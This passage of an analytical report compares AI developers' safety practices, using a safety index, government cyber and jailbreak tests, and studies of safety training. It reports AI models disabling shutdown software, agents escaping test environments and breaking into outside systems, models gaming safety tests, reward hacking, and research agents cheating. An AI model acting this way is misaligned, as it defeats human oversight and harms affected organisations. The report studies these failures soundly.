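Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, but a published framework can still be weak. The reviewers found that xAI's framework doesn't say who has the authority to act on it, and they called its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but earned a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

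The institute also sent the companies a survey that asked about their technical safety teams. Z.ai reported one team, its Safety Center, with "10+" technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around the model's refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several teams, some of which do longer-term research such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only Z.ai gave a headcount, so the survey doesn't show how much larger the incumbents' teams are.

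In some other answers, Z.ai claimed to do at least as much as an incumbent. It said its written policy requires it to notify a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company. Z.ai also said that in the past year it had held a live emergency drill and practised withdrawing a model worldwide. The Future of Life Institute could not verify any company's answers. If Z.ai's are true, a developer with a small safety team and no published framework can still prepare for an emergency.

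### How much of the gap is disclosure?

Companies that publish more tend to score higher because the reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot judge some important precautions, such as spending on security to prevent model theft.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it gives a company the chance to earn credit on others. The effect may not be large, since Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and finished only 0.01 points behind Z.ai. xAI, which skipped the survey for the first time, fell from fourth place to seventh.

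Large Chinese developers publish few safety results for their models. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release. SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a specific model, so a result for a company's main model did not count for the smaller versions. This probably makes the percentage look worse than the companies' practice. The firm also warns that the lack of a published result doesn't prove a model wasn't tested. DeepSeek, for instance, says it tests its models for safety and has internal systems for managing risk.

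Secrecy is still a safety problem, even when a company does careful work behind it. Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a test they have never seen, and other developers can't learn from it. But a newcomer that tests carefully and publishes nothing needs different treatment from one that doesn't test. (China also relies more on government standards and filings than on public corporate pledges, so its companies have less reason to publish a framework.)

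Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. These are reasons to distrust small differences between scores, but they don't explain why Mistral did badly on standard safety benchmarks or why it has no framework, which an open-weight developer could publish as easily as anyone else.

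The index also doesn't cover the countries where many late entrants might appear. It includes companies from North America, Europe and Asia, but all the Asian ones are Chinese, with none from the Gulf states, South Korea or India. It also can't show how a state-backed project in a country new to frontier AI would behave.

### What happens when outsiders test the models?

Testing a model directly avoids much of the disclosure problem, because the testers don't need to take the developer's word for anything. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large differences in security:

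- When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models went along with 8%.
- AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them when they ran on that DeepSeek model as when they ran on leading American ones.

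CAISI has an interest in the result. Its instructions were to compare American AI with that of "adversaries", and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that American AI dominates. Still, the differences it found are very large, and other testers have found weak safeguards in later Chinese models.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks. The testers had switched off the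 American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison covers capability and not how readily the models refuse.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was closer to the frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports results from several testers. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar assessment. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model. It also reported that fairly simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

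Z.ai and DeepSeek seem to be further behind the leading American developers in safety practice than in capability, even allowing for how little the Chinese companies disclose. NIST estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems in cyber capability, and an earlier NIST evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in general capability. If safety practice lagged by the same amount, the two companies' index scores in July 2026 would roughly match the leaders' scores in December 2025, when Anthropic had 2.67 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Instead, Z.ai had 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. A compute cap would help them close the capability gap but wouldn't directly narrow the safety gap.

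The safety gap can change, though. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 tests on an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of them, including tests of blackmail and of access to dangerous tools. When warned only that shutdown was coming, it still disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when testers told it to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access, which makes this a rare independent assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

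A wider comparison makes the division between incumbents and followers look less neat. Gray Swan, an American AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Another measures resistance to *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results, where lower is better:

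| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | not given | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | not given |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | not given | 94.3% |

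The test results don't fit a single ranking of developers from careful to careless. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, and those from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst for reward hacking. But Google DeepMind had both the model most resistant to prompt injection and a model in a cheaper product line that cheated more often than xAI's. The model that attackers compromised most easily came from Nvidia, an extremely rich American company.

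Testers also cannot be sure that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Fangcun noticed the same thing with DeepSeek's model. Chinese and American models may therefore behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and a late entrant with little testing experience might be slower to notice.

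### How good is the incumbents' own record?

Comparing newcomers with incumbents is of little use if the incumbents' own safety practices are getting worse. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came too close to dangerous limits. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor behaves differently, and its leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's framework no longer contains the pause commitments of earlier versions.

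These changes make careless newcomers more dangerous. When an incumbent's safeguards depend on what competitors do, a late entrant that skips a precaution can let the incumbent skip it too. Careless entrants could then increase the risk from incumbents as well as adding their own, as in the earlier example.

The incumbents also had serious accidents in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate case, OpenAI agents accessed Australian government websites without permission. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and admitted the company should have told the government sooner. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents involving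 its own agents.

The Straits Times reported that there was no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped their operators' control. This does not establish that trailing developers are at least as careful as the leaders, because evidence supports two other explanations for the difference.

One is that the leaders' models are better at escaping. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found and combined several security flaws. In CAISI's tests, the best American models achieved the most severe kind of software break-in on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Chinese agents seem to have similar tendencies but less ability. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the analyst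 Colville reviewed Chinese companies' technical papers and found agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment.

The other explanation is that a Chinese company might not tell the public about an escape. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to publish them. Colville notes that American companies have no general duty to publish them either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic did. Z.ai removed from its website a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that future findings would go through state databases. No Chinese escape has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened.

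Better models and fuller disclosure probably explain much of the difference, but they don't excuse OpenAI. A developer should build containment strong enough for the model it is testing, and OpenAI's failed. Its survey answers had already shown a related weakness, which was that outside testers finished their safety tests only after many of OpenAI's own teams had started using the model. The reviewers recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it begins. They had also given OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the joint highest grade, on evidence collected about a month before the Hugging Face attack. A late entrant that matched OpenAI's grade would therefore not necessarily be safe.

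Experience can even make an organisation less careful. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, until the launch of *Challenger* in 1986 killed seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*, argues that frontier AI companies face the same pressures. They are pushed to ship products, they treat past releases without disaster as proof of safety, and they write and enforce most of their own rules.

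If this is right, incumbents may become more relaxed about safety while newcomers catch up. But the argument rests on three famous disasters, chosen because investigators documented them so well. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how organisations drift but not how often the drift ends in failure. Nor can they show whether an experienced developer is more or less dangerous than a new one. A newcomer would also face commercial pressure, and could cite the incumbents' years without a catastrophe as a reason not to worry.

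### Is lateness the cause?

Founding dates partly support the idea that newer companies are less careful. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all started in 2023, have the three lowest scores in the index. But Anthropic, which has the highest score, started in 2021, six years after OpenAI and two years after Z.ai.

Anthropic was an unusual late entrant. Its founders came from OpenAI, so it began with people who had already built frontier models. They set it up largely to work on safety, and the company still describes its origin as a safety research laboratory. Its example shows that a newcomer can overtake an established developer in safety practice within a few years, but not that a newcomer without those people or that purpose would do the same.

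Money doesn't explain the ranking well either. xAI has raised billions of dollars but scores lower than Z.ai, which has far less computing power than the American leaders and may find it hard to spare chips and staff for safety tests. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, but its score is about half of Anthropic's.

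Meta overtook xAI within seven months, though neither company became much older or poorer in that time. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 after it published a more detailed framework and ran more tests, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The company stopped answering the survey, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Both scores seem to have followed decisions by the companies' leaders, although the new indicator on safety incidents may have made xAI's fall look steeper.

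After the previous edition, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, blamed competition and a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025). These may explain why even the best company gets only a C+, but they explain the differences between companies less well. Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI, although the two compete in the same market under much the same American laws. Mistral, which comes last, is based in the European Union, where the law on AI safety is among the strictest.

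Releasing open-weight models may matter more. All four companies without a published framework are known for such models. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it loses most of that control once people have downloaded the model. This would help explain the poor results for Nvidia as well as for the Chinese companies. Lateness may still matter indirectly, because a company that is behind may give its model away if few people would pay for the second-best one, and so give up those safeguards.

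Trailing developers may also have done less safety work because their models were less dangerous. A company has little reason to run an expensive test for biological-weapons risk on a model that obviously can't help anyone build a weapon. If this is the main cause, safety practice should improve as the models become more capable, and late entrants would be more careful by the time they reached the cap.

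The evidence from Z.ai is mixed. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, which suggests it saw the model as more dangerous than earlier ones. It then released the parameters for anyone to download, and the model still attempted every offensive task Irregular gave it.

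## Which safety methods can a late entrant copy cheaply?

The leading companies had to invent many of their safety methods and pay for the experiments that failed. A late entrant can read about the methods that worked, download much of the data and software, and pay only to apply them. If most safety work can be copied this way, newcomers could be about as careful as incumbents within months of wanting to be.

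Followers already save money on capabilities by copying. Epoch AI notes that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, and that copying lets a rival skip some of them. Safety methods should spread even more easily, because an incumbent that shares a way to stop models helping with weapons also protects itself, whereas sharing a way to train better models helps its competitors. A cap would add to the newcomers' advantage, because by the time they reached it, incumbents would have spent years running models trained with the same amount of compute and would know which safeguards had held up.

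Copying a safety method can be fast. In December 2024, OpenAI described *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. Although OpenAI kept its training data private, two university-led groups had built and published their own versions by April 2025.

### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax*, or safety tax, is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the difficulty of applying a method and the capability lost as part of this tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method when both are small.

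Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the performance part precisely. If *J(θ₀)* is a model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and *J(θ)* is its score afterwards, the tax is

*T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))*.

Under this formula, a model whose score falls from 56.3 to 55.2 has a tax of 1.1 points, and one whose score improves has a tax of zero. The formula leaves out *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down harmless requests, although customers notice that too.

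### Training a model to refuse

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that score well. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, reported using 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for imitation training and 60 for reinforcement learning. (A petaflop/s-day is about 8.6×10^19 operations.) Together, these two stages added less than 2% to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used for GPT-3's main training.

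Post-training has grown since then because developers also use it to teach reasoning, which typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. But basic safety training now needs much less human labour. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in 2023, while in newer methods a model writes the training examples, guided by written principles.

DeepSeek-R1 has been a popular model for practising safety methods. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that it gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. This was unsurprising because DeepSeek had not given it extensive safety training. DeepSeek also published smaller models distilled from R1, which a university can afford to retrain.

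For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 41,000. They wrote policies for eight kinds of harm, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 answered each request with the relevant policy in its instructions, and GPT-4o marked the reasoning and answer on three criteria. The team kept only examples with full marks on all three, then reduced these to a balanced set of 1,000. In a comparison on two models, training on this set produced safety scores 20.9 points higher than training on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples.

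In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a simple instruction to refuse whenever it detected an obvious risk. They collected 15,000 clear refusals and trained the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on them once.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a stronger teacher model. They made two copies of the model and gave one an extra instruction about safety. The other copy learned to match the first copy's word choices without seeing the instruction. Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

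| Study | Model (parameters) | Training data | Chips | Safety score | Reasoning or knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | R1 distilled (8 billion) | 1,000 examples | 8 A5000s | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1 distilled (32 billion) | 1,000 examples | not listed | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1 distilled (32 billion) | 15,000 examples | A800s | harm under attack: 0.73 → 0.27 | 69.7 → 70.3 |
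| Fu and colleagues | R1 distilled (8 billion) | SafeChain prompts | 4 A100s | 67.0 → 93.1 | 73.0 → 71.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1 distilled (7 billion) | 2,000 examples | 8 H200s | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | Full R1 (671 billion) | 15,000 examples | 1,024 Ascend 910B3s | 94.6 → 98.8 | 86.6 → 85.3 |

The table shows large safety gains for a small loss of reasoning, but it doesn't rank the methods because the studies used different tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the average score rose only because the model became more truthful. The average on the four maths, science and coding tests fell by about a point.

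Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model fully answered 90% of a set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts before training and 9.6% afterwards. They describe the increase in refusals as "slight", but few people would pay for an assistant that restrictive. The rate for their largest model fell less, from 94% to 79.2%. When Sun and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models on harmless prompts, the original refused under 5% of them, the one trained on STAR-1 refused 35%, and their own refused 22%. Wang and colleagues found that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

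Sun and colleagues try to protect reasoning mathematically. Each training step moves the parameters in some direction. If the step that improves safety, *g_s*, would make reasoning worse, they replace it with

*g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r*,

where *g_r* is the step that improves reasoning. In two dimensions, if *g_s* is (2, −1) and *g_r* is (0, 1), the correction gives (2, 0). The model still moves towards safety but no longer moves away from reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and the full R1 still lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

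### What would it cost at the cap?

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards, or six card-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 per card-hour, the training would cost $6.

For a larger model, a common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, Wang and colleagues limited each to 8,192 tokens, and they went through the set five times. For a model with a trillion parameters, the total is at most

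6 × 10^12 × (1,000 × 8,192 × 5) ≈ 2.5×10^20 FLOP.

This kind of safety training uses about one two-millionth of the compute of a training run at a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about 1/400 of MIRI's proposed post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, so even that strict limit would leave plenty of room for it.

Reinforcement learning costs more. Sun and colleagues ran 500 steps on 1,024 Chinese-made chips to train the full R1. If each step took ten minutes, which is a guess, the run would need about 85,000 chip-hours, or $170,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A developer that could afford a training run at the compute cap could easily afford that.

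A safety method that changes the main training run could require much more extra compute than one that adds a short stage afterwards. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to reason took about 15 GPU-hours, or 20 to 22 with a penalty that kept it from drifting away from safe behaviour. If a method added a third to the operations in a run at the cap, the developer would have to shrink the rest of the run by a quarter to comply. A compute cap could therefore discourage some safety methods unless its rules exempted them.

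### Free tests, filters and documents

A newcomer can also copy the tools for checking a model. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is free software for writing tests, running them on different models and scoring the answers. Anthropic's Petri is an open-source tool that runs simulated conversations to see whether a model will misbehave. With these tools, a newcomer doesn't have to write the software itself, but it still has to pay for computing and find people who can interpret the results. It also has to find suitable tests, and people who write very good tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons may have good reason not to publish them.

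*Safeguard models* are separate models that flag harmful requests and answers so that a service can block them. Llama Guard and WildGuard are free to download, and *GR-SAP* (2026) found that the two gave consistent results across four datasets and four models. An 8-billion-parameter safeguard model needs roughly a fifth as much computation per token as DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The proportion would be smaller for a larger main model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated its own model's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rated the model's safety as much better when the company's risk-control system was added.

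Published safety frameworks and test reports cost almost nothing to copy. They show a newcomer which dangers to test for and which safeguards others thought necessary. A published document can also quickly become training data, as Wang and colleagues showed with three companies' usage rules. But a copied framework has no effect until someone decides who must follow it.

### Are trailing developers using these methods?

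Researchers are already reusing the STAR-1 safety data. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trained models on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples and 2,000 more from the larger set behind it. Sun and colleagues started their training with 100 STAR-1 prompts and took the rest of their safety data from other public collections. One member of Sun's team works at Alibaba and two work at a consumer-finance company in the Ant group. The Future of Life Institute reported that Alibaba has safety work in both its Qwen model team and its company security team, and that Z.ai builds some safety research into its products.

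None of this shows that Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek used STAR-1 or its successors in a model they released. There is also evidence that low cost isn't enough to get developers to adopt a safety method. Sixteen months after STAR-1 appeared, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index still have no published framework, although they could adapt one in a few weeks.

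A follower may have reasons not to use a cheap method. Over-refusal annoys customers, and a company trying to win users from a better-known rival may not want to risk it. Wang and colleagues also released the STAR-1 dataset only for non-commercial research, so a company would need permission or would have to rebuild it, which the published recipe makes fairly easy. Copying costs therefore explain little of the present gap in safety practice, and making the methods cheaper would probably not close it.

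### Is refusing the easy part?

*Deeper alignment* concerns how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. A model can refuse every harmful request and still lie to its user or cheat on a task.

Refusal may be easy to teach because it depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. Fu and colleagues compared a model's word choices on 500 harmful requests with and without a safety instruction. The differences were largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. Once an answer begins with "Sure", the model tends to continue with it, so safety training can achieve a lot by changing the beginning. Deception during a long task may have no such obvious place to correct.

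Even refusal training doesn't stop a determined attacker. Fu and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter R1 model on 159 harmful behaviours after this training, and at least one human-written jailbreak still worked for 98.7% of them. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request worked for 32.1%, down from 57.2% before training.

### Could AI do the research?

Anthropic has also studied whether AI agents can find ways to reduce deeper alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, they gave five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a small open-weight model to improve. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single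 H200 chip. Other software scored the results on several public tests, whose questions the agents never saw, and rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

For all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on a further test the agents didn't know about. Methods chosen for follow-up also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri's simulated conversations. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had tackled. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

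Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five would cost $960 for 48 hours, plus the cost of compute for training. A follower without a model like Opus 4.8 could rent one for as long as an incumbent was willing to sell access. It could also use the results directly, because Chen and colleagues published their code. They had barred the agents from copying answers from stronger models, and about 74% of the methods instead used text written by the model being trained.

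The agent may not need to be more capable than the model it improves. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of around 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on Petri's tests to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, so a late entrant starting with a badly behaved model might do much worse. The score also covers only the ten problems in the study.

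Agents also need a reliable test to improve against, and no test exists for failures that nobody has discovered. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by writing training data that imitated a test. The researchers caught attempts in only 2.4% of cases and excluded those cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A newcomer with few safety experts would be especially likely to miss such errors.

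### Why can others remove the safety training?

Anyone can continue training an open-weight model. In *DANGERLENS* (2026), attacks on a very small safety-trained model succeeded 0.2% of the time. After further training on 200 harmful examples, they succeeded 18.5% of the time, or 25.4% if the model's earlier training had included harmful material. These are averages of three runs at one model size, but they suggest that a newcomer could inherit weaknesses from a badly trained open-weight model even after retraining it.

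Safety training of this kind mostly teaches a model when to refuse. It does not reliably erase what the model knows, so a little further training can bring the harmful answers back. DeepSeek warns in its report on R1 that further training could compromise that model's protections. Someone with the parameters can also edit them directly. Chen and colleagues' agents made models refuse more reliably partly by changing the "refusal direction", an internal pattern connected with refusing, and the same kind of edit can weaken refusals. Filters are even easier to remove, because a person running the model at home can leave them out.

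Further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, so training in reasoning may have weakened V3's safeguards. A developer therefore has to repeat its safety tests after every further round of training.

### Will today's methods work at the cap?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those a high cap would allow. Training even the full DeepSeek-R1 took less than a hundredth of the compute allowed by a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP.

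The evidence is mixed on whether safety training works better on larger models. With STAR-1, safety scores rose from 90.3% for the smallest model to 96.1% for the largest. With RealSafe-R1, larger models remained more dangerous after training. The smallest fully complied with 6.6% of a set of harmful requests from real conversations, and the largest with 31.8%. Sun and colleagues' method still worked on the full R1, but the model's final answers were already safe 94.6% of the time on their test, which left little room for improvement. Its reasoning improved more, with the score for recognising risks rising from 38% to 73%.

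More capable models may also develop problems that are harder to find. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Researchers could then try far fewer fixes than when each experiment took half an hour. Chen and colleagues also note that tests become too easy as models improve, so someone has to write new ones.

A cap would help here if it kept new models similar to ones that incumbents had already studied, and if the incumbents published their findings. Better algorithms could still make a late entrant's model more capable than an incumbent's older one, or make it fail in different ways. The late entrant could copy the incumbent's safety training cheaply, but it would have to test the result on its own model, and tests for failures that take days to appear could cost far more than the safety training.

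## Which parts of safety practice must each developer build for itself?

A late entrant can copy an incumbent's training recipes, test software and written policies. It still has to protect its own computers, decide who has the authority to stop a release, and find people who can use what it copied. Some of this work takes weeks, but some may take longer than catching up on compute.

A developer can also copy a policy without following it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

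### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

People who do skilled work usually know more than they can write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define this *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Documents and computer files therefore can't fully transfer it, and people mostly learn it by working with someone who has it.

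MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, sets out the pair's evidence from nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out important physics, so designers needed judgement to know which results to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and couldn't.

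The history of the atomic bomb supports the same conclusion. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because the engineering was much harder than expected from the physics. Britain then tried to copy the American design. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory, but the copy took five years, longer than the original. The British never learned to stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from a spy and took four years.

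These times include making the plutonium, so they don't measure how long it took to learn bomb design. Livermore, a second American laboratory, is a better measure because it could use American nuclear material and read Los Alamos's documents. It opened in September 1952 and had its first successful test in March 1955, after three failures or disappointments. But Livermore deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos at first, which made its task harder.

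There is also evidence against the theory. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, Livermore gave three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons only unclassified information. They produced a design, but a design on paper is far from a working bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and so had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing.

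AI safety practice is probably easier to copy than the ability to build a nuclear bomb. Software can be copied exactly, and a developer can repeat most tests thousands of times, whereas each nuclear test was expensive and destroyed the nearest instruments. But a safety team still needs judgement about which results to trust.

### Why learning takes expertise

A newcomer may also fail to see which published advice matters. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that this capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming.

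Cohen and Levinthal tested indirectly whether firms do research partly to understand other people's. If they do, they should spend more on research where outside knowledge is harder to use. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder for firms to use than applied science, which is closer to their needs. They compared research spending in 1,719 business units of American manufacturers from 1975 to 1977 with research managers' ratings of how relevant each field was to their industry. In one version of the analysis, higher ratings for basic sciences went with higher research spending (a coefficient of 0.189), while higher ratings for applied sciences went with slightly lower spending (−0.080). This fits the theory, but the study measured spending rather than learning and did not examine safety.

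Cohen and Levinthal also describe *lockout*, in which a firm that doesn't invest in a fast-moving field may stop noticing new developments there and so never see a reason to start investing. A trailing developer that puts off safety work until it reaches the cap could be locked out this way even if everything it needs is public.

### Finding out what a model can really do

*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. An evaluator may reword the task, give the model better tools, let it try many times or train away its refusals. If the evaluator does this badly, a dangerous model can look safe.

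Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who tried once would miss the ability 90% of the time, one who tried ten times would miss it 35% of the time, and one who tried thirty times would miss it 4% of the time. Extra attempts require only more computing, but an evaluator also has to work out why attempts failed. If the model lacked a tool that an attacker could easily supply, the low score understates its ability.

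The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. They found no data from xAI on whether its models could do AI research. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so expertise is concentrated in the leading companies. A cap might weaken that advantage, because many more people would work with models at the same level.

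AI evaluators probably don't need the five to ten years that weapons designers did. They get results in hours, and the work is so new that few people can have done it for a decade. Two or three years seems more likely, though that is a guess.

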